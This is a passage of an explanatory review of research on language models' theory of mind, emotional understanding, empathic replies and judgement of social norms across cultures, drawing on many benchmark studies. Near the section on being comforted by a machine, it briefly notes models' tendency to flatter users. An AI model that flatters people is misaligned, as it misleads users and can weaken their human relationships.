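The human column shows how the majority answered each statement, which Street and colleagues counted as the human answer. Each of the 29,259 participants judged a single statement, and about 200 people judged each one. As with consensus scoring, the majority's answers are presumably more accurate than a typical individual's, so the comparison probably understates how well the models do against a typical adult.

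Street and colleagues also report that GPT-4 outperformed adults at the sixth order, but their own statistical test found no significant difference there. Each order had only 14 statements, each put to the model in four slightly different ways. The gap between GPT-4's 93% and the adults' 82% is six answers out of 56, and one or two statements could produce it. People did clearly better at the fifth order than at the fourth, which is odd if longer chains are harder. The researchers speculate that a different mental process takes over at the fifth order. A simpler explanation is that a few of the fourth-order statements happened to be difficult, though the researchers looked for anything unusual about those statements and found nothing.

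They also asked about plain facts from the stories, using statements as long as those about mental states. GPT-4 got 94% of the factual ones right and people got 98%. Both did worse on mental states, so sentence length wasn't the only difficulty.

### What the classic tests no longer measure

Although some of these papers are recent, the models in them date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. The tests also leave newer models little room to improve, since GPT-4 already matched or beat people on four of Strachan's five tests. GPT-5 got full marks on the theory-of-mind questions that Hendrycks and colleagues used. At a workshop in January 2026, the Oxford psychologist Geoff Bird called on researchers to abandon inadequate tests (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026, *ToM4AI 2026*).

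One response is to make stories that a model can't have seen. For *INTUIT*, Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues wrote 24 story templates by hand and used a program to fill in names, objects and places, which gave 5,760 versions. Small changes alter the right answer, such as whether a guest drops a glass ornament or puts it down gently, or whether an onlooker is watching or looking away. The test covers physical as well as social common sense, and 147 people took parts of it.

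When a story needed one inference, people got about 86% of the control questions right. GPT-4o was about three points behind them overall, and three smaller OpenAI models were further behind. Compared with people, all four models lost ground on questions about what a character intended, by 10 points for GPT-4o and by up to 28 for the others. They gained 7 to 15 points on questions about what a character felt. Results on beliefs varied by model.

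When a story needed two inferences at once, people's scores fell sharply and GPT-4o matched them. Prunty and colleagues suspect that people missed small details in the text, such as whether someone was looking away, and would do better if they watched the scene. Spelling mistakes lowered GPT-4o's score by about six points, and stray capital letters lowered it by about five. The capitals lowered the scores of two of the smaller models by a further 11 points. Nobody gave the misspelt stories to people, but a few stray capitals seem unlikely to make an adult misjudge what a character believes. All four models have since had successors, so the gaps may have closed.

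### Knowing what she knows, and using it

Another kind of test measures whether a model uses a belief it has correctly identified. *SimpleToM* (2024), by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, leaves out words such as "sees" and "thinks" from its stories, because models can often answer by matching "notices" with "does not notice". The reader has to supply ordinary knowledge, such as the fact that nobody can see through a can of crisps.

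The question about Mary and the mouldy crisps that Hendrycks and colleagues use as a sample is of this type. SimpleToM would ask three things about her:

- Is Mary likely to know that the crisps are mouldy?
- What will she probably do next, pay for them or report the mould?
- She pays for them. Was that reasonable?

According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), leading models scored over 95% on what the character knows, below 50% on what she will do, and below 25% on whether her action was reasonable, even though anyone who can answer the first question has everything needed to answer the other two. SimpleToM first appeared in October 2024, so these figures may well describe older models than today's.

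The last two scores are worse than guessing, which would get half right because the question about behaviour offers two options. Scores below half mean that the models repeatedly made the same mistake, answering as if Mary knew what the story had told the reader. The SimpleToM scores cast doubt on Strachan and colleagues' suggestion that false-belief stories might be easier for machines than for people because a machine has no point of view of its own to set aside. Unless the question directs a model to Mary's knowledge, the model seems to base its answer on having read that the crisps are mouldy.

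*Beyond Sally-Anne*, a test from July 2026 named after the best-known false-belief story, does away with stories altogether. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had two copies of the same model try to choose the same word from a list without communicating. The game depends on a Schelling point, a choice that people can converge on without talking because it stands out to each of them. One copy might play a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the list might be "bicycle, scalpel, fabric, stitches". The best choice depends on who knows what:

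| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | stitches | it fits both jobs |
| The tailor knows the surgeon's job, but the surgeon doesn't know the tailor's | scalpel | the surgeon can't aim for a word that suits a tailor |
| Neither knows the other's job | bicycle | it favours neither job |

Both players also know which of these situations they are in. Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time when one or both players knew the other's job. When only one player knew, most other models succeeded in 20–30% of games, compared with about 6% expected from random choice. Typically the informed player failed to account for its partner's lack of information. When neither player knew the other's job, most models almost always failed without extra prompting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled. When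 the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew, most models still succeeded in only 10–30% of games.

These results show a large gap between models, but it is unclear how far they show a gap between models and people, because no people played. Twelve of the fourteen models were small, with 31 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios, judged the players' reasoning, and ranked first. The word lists presumably reflect its own associations, which gave it an advantage. "Bicycle" also may not be the only sensible answer, since a clever tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that her partner is a surgeon and choose "stitches".

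The models' written reasoning is more informative than their scores. Rocca and colleagues found many failures in which a model confused its own knowledge with its partner's, and many others in which it correctly described what both players knew but then chose the wrong word. The second kind of failure resembles the one in SimpleToM, but it occurred in a game that had no story to misread.

### Looking inside the model

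Test scores can't show how a model reaches an answer, so some researchers examine the network itself. Each layer of a language model turns every piece of text into a list of numbers, often thousands long. If some of these numbers change reliably with what a character believes, they may be how the model represents that belief. Researchers can then alter those numbers and see whether the model's answers change. If the answers stay the same, the model may not be using those numbers to track beliefs.

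Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain regions involved in thinking about other minds. They compared stories about mistaken people with stories about things that are out of date. In a story of the first kind, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out running. In one of the second kind, a printed bus timetable still shows the old departure time after the route has changed. Both stories involve a mismatch with reality, but only the first involves a person's belief. The researchers recorded the activity of the model's internal units just before it answered, and selected the units that differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of the total. They did the same with stories about bargaining games, moral intentions and communication, then set the selected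 units to zero and retested the model.

In people, working out what others believe seems to be connected to working out what they imply. To understand that "It's a bit hot in here" is a request, a listener has to consider what the speaker wants, and brain studies find some overlap between the regions involved. One study examined whether language models use the same mechanisms for both. Across 48 openly available models, those that did well on theory of mind also tended to do well on implied meaning, with a correlation of 0.68. A model's theory of mind score predicted its implied meaning score better than its general language ability did.

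Switching off the chosen units in 20 of the models lowered scores on both kinds of task more than switching off an equal number of comparison units did. Scores on general language tests did not clearly fall. These results support the idea of a "social world model", a shared set of representations of people's mental states that a model reuses for different tasks.

The support is weaker than it sounds, because most of the harm came from switching off that many units, whichever they were. Switching off the belief-related units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 on the study's statistical scale, only 0.06 more than switching off the comparison units. For implied meaning, the drop was 0.30, only 0.07 more than with the comparison units. Only three of the eight ways of choosing units clearly produced this extra harm. Tsvilodub and colleagues also couldn't show that implied meaning suffered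 more than general language ability.

Switching off the same units also damaged entity tracking, the ability to follow objects through a text as they move or change. This makes sense because a false-belief story requires the reader to track both where the key is and where Anna last saw it. The shared units may therefore form a general system for tracking information, which models also use to track what people believe. Such a system would be less specifically social than the name "social world model" implies, but it could still support social reasoning.

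*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) attributes belief tracking to a more specific operation, in which a language model retrieves information from earlier in a text when a later word depends on it. In the example of Anna's key, the model would go back from the question to the part of the story where she last saw the key. Unlike a memorised answer, such an operation would work with any names and objects.

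### Shortcuts and general procedures

The simplest shortcuts no longer explain what strong models do. A model that always names the old hiding place fails Kosinski's matched stories, and one that always assumes ignorance fails Strachan's follow-up. But strong models may still use subtler shortcuts. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) want researchers to borrow methods from the study of animals, as Melanie Mitchell also recommends, and to test whether learned associations could explain Kosinski's results (*Do large language models have a theory of mind?*). According to Dolan, Kosinski replies to sceptics that human intelligence could also be called "just" pattern recognition.

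A shortcut and a general procedure differ mainly in how many situations they cover. The rule about the last move that two people both saw is a shortcut, but it works for any object, any names and any number of moves, and fails only when somebody watches unseen. People probably use such rules too, which may be one reason adults failed half of the altered stories. To predict how a model will behave, it helps to know where its rules stop working.

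The evidence suggests that the strongest models have a fairly general procedure for working out who knows what, at least when a question or prompt directs them to use it. GPT-4 adjusted its answers to new evidence about what a speaker knew, and Gemini 3.1 Pro allowed for a partner's ignorance in a game unlike any standard test. The procedure is less dependable when the question doesn't mention knowledge or belief, as is usual outside a test. For example, the sister who wants to sell her mother's house will ask an AI system what to write to her brother, not what he believes. The system will have to work out for itself that he doesn't know that she thinks he has forgotten those weekends.

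## Understanding emotions and responding to them

Even if an AI system works out what the brother believes about those weekends, it still has to judge how he will feel when his sister's message arrives. Responding well to someone's emotions takes roughly four steps:

1. Infer the emotion from the situation. The brother changes the subject whenever the weekends come up, which looks like indifference but is shame.
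2. Foresee how it will change. If she mentions them in front of his friends, the shame will probably turn to anger.
3. Choose a response. She could ring him, write to him, or wait until they have a valuation.
4. Express it. "Those weekends were hard for me" and "You never once thanked me" are about the same grievance, but he will answer them differently.

Multiple-choice tests mostly cover the first and third steps, with little on the second. To test the fourth, someone has to read and judge actual replies. None of the tests and experiments below involve faces or voices.

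### Five tests with answer keys

In one test question about understanding emotions, Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor is leaving. Test-takers choose whether he most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The answer is presumably relief, since something bad is ending.

Questions about managing emotions are harder to mark. In one, a colleague you like tells you in tears that he has lost his job and that you will be taking over his projects. You have a meeting in ten minutes. You could:

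- listen until he is calmer, and perhaps be late;
- cancel the meeting, take him for coffee and offer your help;
- explain that the meeting matters too much, and suggest talking later in the week;
- bring him along, so that you can plan the handover with your supervisor;
- cancel the meeting and start on the handover at once.

At least two of these seem kind, and a sensible person might pick either.

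Both questions come from tests used in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025). The six models tested were ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took five tests ten times, in a separate conversation each time, in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, and people averaged 56%.

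| Test | Task | Basis of the answer key | Guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | name the emotion an event would cause | appraisal theory | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (Blends) | identify two mixed or successive emotions | cues that research links to each emotion | 20% | 67% | 85% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | choose the most effective action for someone | expert judgement | 25% | 52% | 78% |
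| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | pick two thoughts you would have when upset at work | research on healthy and unhealthy coping | 50% | 56% | 86% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | pick what you would do about someone else's emotion | conflict management theory | 20% | 45% | 75% |

The answer keys reflect psychologists' views rather than a vote among ordinary people, so the models didn't do well just by predicting the most popular answer. Appraisal theory holds that an emotion depends on how someone evaluates an event, for example whether it is good or bad for them and who caused it. In the test of blended emotions, the cues include a racing heart or a wish that the moment would last. The regulation test counts acceptance and planning as healthy, and brooding and blaming as unhealthy, with half a mark for picking one of each. The last test relies on a theory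 about when to accommodate, collaborate, compromise, compete or avoid, and each of the five is the right answer to four of its 20 questions. The characters are fictional, so the answers can't be checked against their own accounts of how they felt. High scores therefore show that the models can identify what psychologists think people usually feel and what usually helps.

The 56% score for people comes from the studies that first validated the tests. The test-takers were mostly students, plus 180 online workers for the blends test. Schlegel and colleagues later gave the same five tests, two of them in shortened form, to 467 British and American adults with an average age in the late thirties. They averaged 62%, and using that figure would cut the models' lead from 25 points to about 19.

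The models' lead on the regulation test is particularly doubtful. People scored 56%, where guessing scores 50%, and it is hard to believe that adults can barely tell planning from brooding. But the test asks what they *would* think if, say, their boss complained after they had finished a big project, and many people know they would brood. A model has no such experience to report, and Schlegel and colleagues say it was told to choose the correct answer. The management test in the last row also asks people what they would most likely do. The models lead by 30 points on each of these two tests, compared with 18, 18 and 26 on the three about somebody else. Schlegel and colleagues point out that tiredness and mood often keep people from doing their best with emotions, and they count a model's consistency as an advantage. Consistency may well help in practice, but it isn't evidence of better understanding.

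On the blends test, the models' average score was one standard deviation above people's. If people's scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six did better than the average model, which puts it clearly above the median adult but well short of outperforming nearly every adult. The tests can't place anyone much more precisely than that. When the 467 adults took the original versions, four of the five tests had an internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) between 0.41 and 0.57, meaning that doing well on one question was only a weak sign of doing well on the others. Psychologists usually want at least 0.7.

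Memorised answers probably don't explain the scores. The questions for the first three tests in the table are available online, while those for the regulation test are under copyright. Yet the models did about as well on the regulation test as on the published test of emotion management, scoring about 70% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

### When the model writes the test

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test, including the answers. Writing a good question is harder than answering one, because the wrong options must be tempting and the right one defensible. Most of the new scenarios were original. A separate group of 434 people compared them with the old ones and found a close match for only 12%.

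Each of the 467 adults took one of the original tests and its new counterpart, without being told that a machine had written the new one. They averaged 62% on the original questions and 63% on the new ones. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the two sets are equally difficult, but this is true only on average. On the emotion management test, scores rose from 69% to 93%, so the new questions were far too easy. On the blends test, scores fell from 68% to 47%. ChatGPT-4 had also written the answer key, so scores may have fallen because the questions were harder or because some answers in the key were wrong.

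People's scores on the original and new versions of the tests correlated at 0.46, which suggests the versions measure partly the same thing. The original tests correlated slightly more strongly with other tests of emotional intelligence, though the difference could be due to chance. Schlegel and colleagues recommend having a model draft questions and people try them out, which seems sensible.

### Judging a reply

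One way to study expression, the fourth step, is to test whether a model can tell a supportive reply from a poor one. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues collected 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another tries to help. Three communication experts (who also co-wrote the paper), many lay raters and three models scored the replies on 21 questions, such as whether the helper encouraged the other person to say more or turned the conversation to themselves.

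No answer key exists for such questions, so the researchers measured agreement, using a statistic called weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Disagreement is the average squared difference between two sets of scores, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. If random pairing of the scores would give an average of 2.0 and the actual average is 0.8, κ is 0.6. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

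Median agreement was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro (the model used for the main analysis), and 0.33 between the experts and the lay raters. The model's slightly higher figure does not mean it outdid the experts, because Kumar and colleagues compared it with the median score of all three experts, which is steadier than any one expert's score and so easier to agree with. The model's prompt also included three examples scored by experts, while most of the lay raters had little or no training.

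The model agreed with the experts most when the evidence was explicit in the text. On whether the helper encouraged the other person to say more, κ was 0.86. The model agreed with them least on whether the helper dismissed the other person's feelings, which can do real damage. There κ was only 0.17, while pairs of experts reached 0.35 to 0.51. In one conversation, the helper answered a complaint by saying that everybody wishes things were different. The experts judged this dismissive because it turned one person's trouble into everyone's, but one lay rater thought it validated the person's emotions.

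In Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026), Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, says that models are only as reliable as the framework they are given. The figures support this, since the model tended to agree with the experts on questions where the experts agreed with one another.

The experts may not be the right standard, however. For some of the conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated how the reply made them feel. On six of the questions, the lay raters agreed with these recipients more closely (weighted kappa of 0.33) than the experts did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and lay raters both rated generously out of politeness. That could explain the gap, because weighted kappa counts a difference in generosity as disagreement. But an expert's idea of a good reply may also be a poor guide to whether a particular person felt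 understood, and a model that has learned to agree with experts would presumably have the same fault.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, found that people feel empathy but regularly fail to put it into words, although they can recognise a more empathic reply when they see one. Personalised coaching from a language model improved their replies more than video training did. So when a machine's reply is better than a person's, the person may have understood the situation just as well but failed to express it.

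### Being comforted by a machine

Surveys cited in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* suggest that nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice. The effect on users may depend both on the wording of the replies and on knowing that they came from a machine, and several experiments have tried to separate these two influences.

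In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak had people describe a complicated situation in their own lives and gave each a reply from either a person or a chatbot. They chose whether to label the reply as AI independently of who had actually written it. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) report in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* that recipients felt more heard and better understood when the chatbot had written the reply, but gave lower ratings to replies labelled as AI.

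Outside observers also prefer AI replies. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), by Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, found that observers rated AI replies as more compassionate than even those of trained crisis responders, whether or not they knew the source. The paper also reports that in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, people felt equally heard by the AI and the human when the replies were accurately labelled.

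*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of labelling a reply as human or AI. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some people that a human had written theirs. Those people found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The benefit shrank if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI. The label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, some participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot's was available at once.

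These results fit together better than they seem to. Let T be the lead that a machine's text has when nobody knows the source, and L the penalty for a label that says "AI". With honest labels, the machine's lead is

T − L.

Rubin and colleagues kept the text the same, so they measured only the effect of labelling it as written by a human or an AI. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the effects of the label and the text roughly cancelled out. The effect of the text depends heavily on who the human writers are, so the AI's lead should shrink when they are good.

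Wenger and colleagues found just this. In their first three studies, people imagined themselves in situations such as arriving at their parents' house and finding that their father had died in his sleep. For each situation, they chose between a human reply and an AI reply, both correctly labelled, and then rated the one they received. In the fourth study, people described situations from their own lives and received replies written for them.

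| Study | Human writers | Chose the human reply | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | undergraduate assistants | 57% | 0.89 |
| 2 | undergraduate assistants | 58% | 0.83 |
| 3 | crisis responders and highly rated volunteers | 62% | 0.18 |
| 4 | online strangers | 58% | 0.26 |

The ratings in the table are for overall quality in the first study and for empathy in the others. People chose humans somewhat more often but rated AI higher. In the first and last studies, about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so some of the difference in ratings could come from which situations they took to AI and which to humans. AI had no reliable advantage over good human writers in how connected people felt to the responder or how authentic the reply seemed.

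All the human writers in these experiments were strangers writing on request. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) points out that claims of AI's superiority also rest on replies to short emotional passages. A friend who hears that someone's father has died may write only "I'm coming over". Judged as text, this would probably rate below four well-made sentences from a chatbot, but most bereaved people would rather have the friend's company.

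There is much less evidence about longer use. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an experiment in which people opened up about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited equally whether they believed they were talking to a person or a machine. For longer periods, Kumar and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues (2025), in which anxiety and depression fell after people used a therapy chatbot. They also cite a study by Fang and colleagues (2025), which followed chatbot users over time, as evidence that such chats can increase emotional dependence. Both could be true, since a therapy program and an all-purpose companion are different products. Wenger and colleagues leave open how people's ratings would change with repeated contact. The Association for Psychological Science warns that support that always agrees could weaken human ties if it replaces them, and a model's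 tendency to flatter its user makes this more likely.

### Whether feeling is needed

Some researchers think that all this misses the point, because the machine feels nothing. *Tool or Companion?* describes the position that simulated empathy can't be genuine, however authentic it looks. People who share someone's feelings usually want to help them, but a model has no such wish. Wenger and colleagues explain that some critics, including the psychologist Anat Perry, also value human empathy partly because the effort it takes shows recipients that they matter. Perry co-authored the nine studies on labels.

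The argument about effort can be made precise. Suppose the sister wonders whether a friend cares about her, and the friend gives up a Saturday to help clear the house. By Bayes' rule,

odds that he cares, after the visit = odds before × P(visit | he cares) / P(visit | he doesn't).

If a friend who cares is six times as likely to visit as one who doesn't, a visit multiplies the odds that the friend cares by six. A chatbot replies at once to anyone who types, so its reply leaves the odds that it cares unchanged, however warm the reply is. This would explain why identical words do more good when they are attributed to a person, and why suspected help from AI spoils the effect.

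But participants in all four of Wenger's studies thought more effort had gone into the AI replies than the human ones. They may have judged effort by how detailed the replies were, or answered as if the machine were a person. Either way, human effort doesn't help much if the recipient can't see it in the reply.

Those on the other side, including Inzlicht and Cameron, think researchers should ask whether the recipient feels comforted and understood. A machine can discuss the same problem repeatedly without tiring, and it is available at any hour to people who have nobody else. On this view, cognitive empathy is enough for sound judgement and useful help. Schlegel and colleagues make a similar point about chatbots that give advice or help people feel heard.

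*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that the recipient's attitude doesn't settle whether empathy is valuable. A parent's empathy is valuable to a child even if the child doesn't recognise it, and therapy can be good for people who distrust therapists. So a lower rating for support labelled as AI doesn't necessarily mean the support was worth less, nor does feeling comforted necessarily mean it was good for the person. The paper also points out that attitudes to AI can change, so the label may not always lower ratings.

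Experiments could settle several of these disagreements, including whether a person or machine has to feel something to judge accurately what someone else feels. A con man who reads people well without sympathising doesn't settle the question, because he has been frightened and humiliated himself and may be drawing on that. A better test would have people privately record what they felt and wanted during a real quarrel, then give their public account of it to a model, to strangers and to close friends, who would each guess what the private record said. If the model guessed as accurately as the friends over many quarrels, feeling would not be necessary for that kind of understanding. The five tests in Schlegel's study can't show this, because their answer keys don't come from the people whose feelings are being judged.

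Researchers could also test whether machine support does lasting good, though this would be slow. They could randomly assign people to several months of support from a machine, a person or both, tell them truthfully which they were getting, and then measure loneliness, sleep and how often they still called their friends. Testing the claim about effort would cost less. Researchers could give recipients the same letter with different true accounts of how long it took to write.

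No experiment could show whether sympathy is worth less when nobody feels it, if the recipient knows this and doesn't mind. Neither a better machine nor a human therapist could solve the sister's problem, because she wants her brother to acknowledge those weekends.

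## Judging what is appropriate and who is in the right

Some questions in the siblings' quarrel are about conduct rather than feelings: whether the brother owes his sister that acknowledgement, whether she may raise it at a family dinner, and which of them is being unreasonable about the house. People settle such questions largely by social norms, the mostly unwritten rules about what is acceptable in a given setting. A language model can learn norms from text, but to advise the sister well it also has to apply them fairly when it has only one side of the story.

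### Choosing the best and the worst thing to do

A situational judgement test describes a difficult social situation and asks for the best and worst of several actions. Employers have used such tests for decades, and people's scores help predict how well they do their jobs. In one question from a German test of teamwork, you and a colleague are having a heated but factual argument about how to handle a task you share. You could:

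- suggest that a team member who isn't involved should mediate;
- ask to postpone the discussion;
- get your colleague to give in by refuting their arguments;
- insist on your position, to defend the best solution.

The test has twelve situations with four options each. Its developers asked 109 experts to rate how effective each option was. The experts had worked as team development consultants for about 16 years on average. In each situation, the highest-rated option counts as the best and the lowest-rated as the worst. The developers release the answer key only on request, so models are unlikely to have had it in their training data.

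Test-takers gain a point for each best or worst option they correctly identify. They lose a point each time they call the best option the worst or the worst option the best, and choosing either of the two options in between scores zero. Totals range from −24 to 24, and random choices average zero.

In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) gave the test to five chatbots, ten times each, and compared them with 276 pilot applicants.

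| Test-taker | Average score | Clearly different from the applicants? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 | yes, higher |
| Microsoft Copilot | 17.5 | yes, higher |
| You.com | 16.8 | yes, higher |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 14.5 | no |
| Pilot applicants | 14.2 | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.9 | no |

The applicants' scores had a standard deviation of 3.27, so Claude's lead was

(19.4 − 14.2) / 3.27 ≈ 1.6 standard deviations.

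If the scores followed a bell curve, that would be about the 94th percentile, with around 15 of the 276 applicants scoring higher. The real scores did not quite follow a bell curve, so the percentile is approximate. Claude still clearly scored higher than most applicants, though not all.

The applicants were in some ways a strong comparison group. They wanted the job, and Mittelstädt and colleagues note that pilot applicants do better on these tests than the general population. But they were 21 on average and mostly male, and presumably few had spent long in a workplace. Experienced managers might have done better. With only twelve questions, the test also measures any one person poorly. In earlier use, its internal consistency ranged from 0.44 to 0.67, about as low as that of the emotional intelligence tests.

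The chatbots' mistakes were more alike than people's. In one situation, all five missed the best option in all ten runs, although 59% of the applicants found it. Five applicants picked at random would all miss it only about 1% of the time. Copilot, ChatGPT and probably You.com used related models from OpenAI, which explains some of the similarity, but Claude and Gemini came from other companies.

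All five chatbots have since had successors, so these scores are out of date. The closest newer result is probably the models' small lead on NICE, which also uses an expert key. Both tests supply the possible responses, but someone who asks for advice usually needs the adviser to think of them.

### Predicting what Americans find acceptable

The usual standard for everyday manners is what most people think. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested models against this standard on 555 scenarios, which combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked models to predict each scenario's average rating, then compared the models' errors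 with how far each person's own ratings were from the average.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, missed the average by 0.68 points, closer than any of the 555 people. It had an unfair advantage because it could give answers such as 6.4, while people had to choose whole numbers. With its predictions rounded, it still beat 553 of them. On the same basis, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of people, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96%.

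These figures come close to the standard of outperforming nearly every adult, but the people gave their own opinions while the models predicted the average, which is what consensus scoring rewards. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that someone who rates a behaviour as inappropriate is reporting a shared standard more than a personal taste. That is partly true, but someone who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus may still know that other passengers disapprove.

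In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), the same group tested this by asking 320 people to estimate the averages. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme ratings even when asked to estimate an average. So the difference between the tasks doesn't fully explain the models' lead, although beating the average person is a weaker result than beating 96% or more.

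A low average error can also hide some very bad individual predictions. The scenarios below are among the ten on which GPT-4.5 did worst:

| Scenario | Americans | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.4 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Reading in class | 7.9 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
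| Kissing at the movies | 4.6 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |

Strimling and colleagues suspect that people took reading in church to mean hymns and scripture, while three of the models treated it as a private and possibly disruptive activity. Mumbling generally sounds rude, but it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. Films and novels may have misled the models about how others in the audience feel about kissing.

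The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.49. At that average correlation, averaging the predictions of four equally good models reduces the typical error by only about a fifth, whereas averaging four independent judges would halve it. The study with 320 people also found that combining models helped little, while combining people helped a great deal and combining both worked best. Someone who doubts a chatbot's view of what is acceptable may therefore learn more by asking several friends than by asking a second chatbot.

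All these studies named a behaviour and asked how acceptable it was. *Where Norms and References Collide* tests whether models use norms without being asked about them, to work out what someone means during household tasks such as tidying and serving. If a host asks a robot to bring a guest "the glass", it should not bring the dirty one. Even the strongest models struggled to make such inferences consistently. Similarly, in SimpleToM, models could identify what a character believed but didn't use it to predict what she would do.

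### When the norms belong to another country

A model that predicts American opinion well may predict opinion elsewhere poorly. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested this with data from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Respondents rated 150 scenarios (15 behaviours in 10 situations) on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Four models estimated the average rating of every scenario in every society.

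The researchers distinguished between misjudging how much societies differ and misjudging which of them are more accepting. To measure the size of the differences, they divided the standard deviation of a model's 90 estimates for a scenario by the standard deviation of the 90 survey averages, so 1 means the right amount of variation. To measure the pattern, they calculated the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies. The table gives the average of each measure over all scenarios, then the share of survey respondents whose own ratings were further from their society's average than the model's estimates were.

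| Model | Variation relative to survey | Correlation across societies | Respondents outperformed, average | Lowest and highest society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 55% | 5% and 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 46% | 2% and 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 82% | 17% and 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 58% | 4% and 99% |

All four models understated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at telling which societies were more accepting. If the ratings follow a bell curve, correlations of 0.23 to 0.33 mean that a model would correctly pick the more accepting of two random societies about 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

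GPT-5 outperformed nearly all the Americans in the earlier study but only 55% of respondents in the average society in this one. Culture doesn't explain the whole drop, because the studies used different scenarios, rating scales and samples. The models also tended to rate behaviour as less acceptable than respondents did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average, which lowered their accuracy in general. But results varied greatly between societies. Even Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four models on this measure, outperformed only 17% of respondents in one society.

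Within a single society, the models' estimates correlated much more strongly with the survey averages, at 0.83 to 0.87. But high accuracy in one country is weak evidence that a model knows what is distinctive about it. Some behaviours, such as talking at a party, are acceptable almost everywhere, so a model could score well in most countries by giving the same answers for all of them.

The models were most accurate about how societies differ over kissing and flirting. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. More generally, the models did better on behaviour that people might object to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write about such differences more openly. If so, a chatbot would be most reliable on the differences that a traveller could also read about in a guidebook.

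Accuracy was somewhat higher in more developed countries. Most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how unusual a society's norms were and how much its ratings varied between scenarios, so greater knowledge of rich countries may not be the cause. A study of moral values found a clearer split, with models overestimating the moral concerns of people in Western nations and underestimating those of people elsewhere (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*).

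When Eriksson and colleagues named no country, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the United States. These default answers weren't especially close to how Americans had rated the scenarios. Someone who asks for advice without saying where they live may therefore get a model's imperfect idea of American manners.

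Asking the models in the local language raised the correlation across societies by only 0.04 to 0.12, and they still underestimated the variation. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model reproduced the differences between their answers, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

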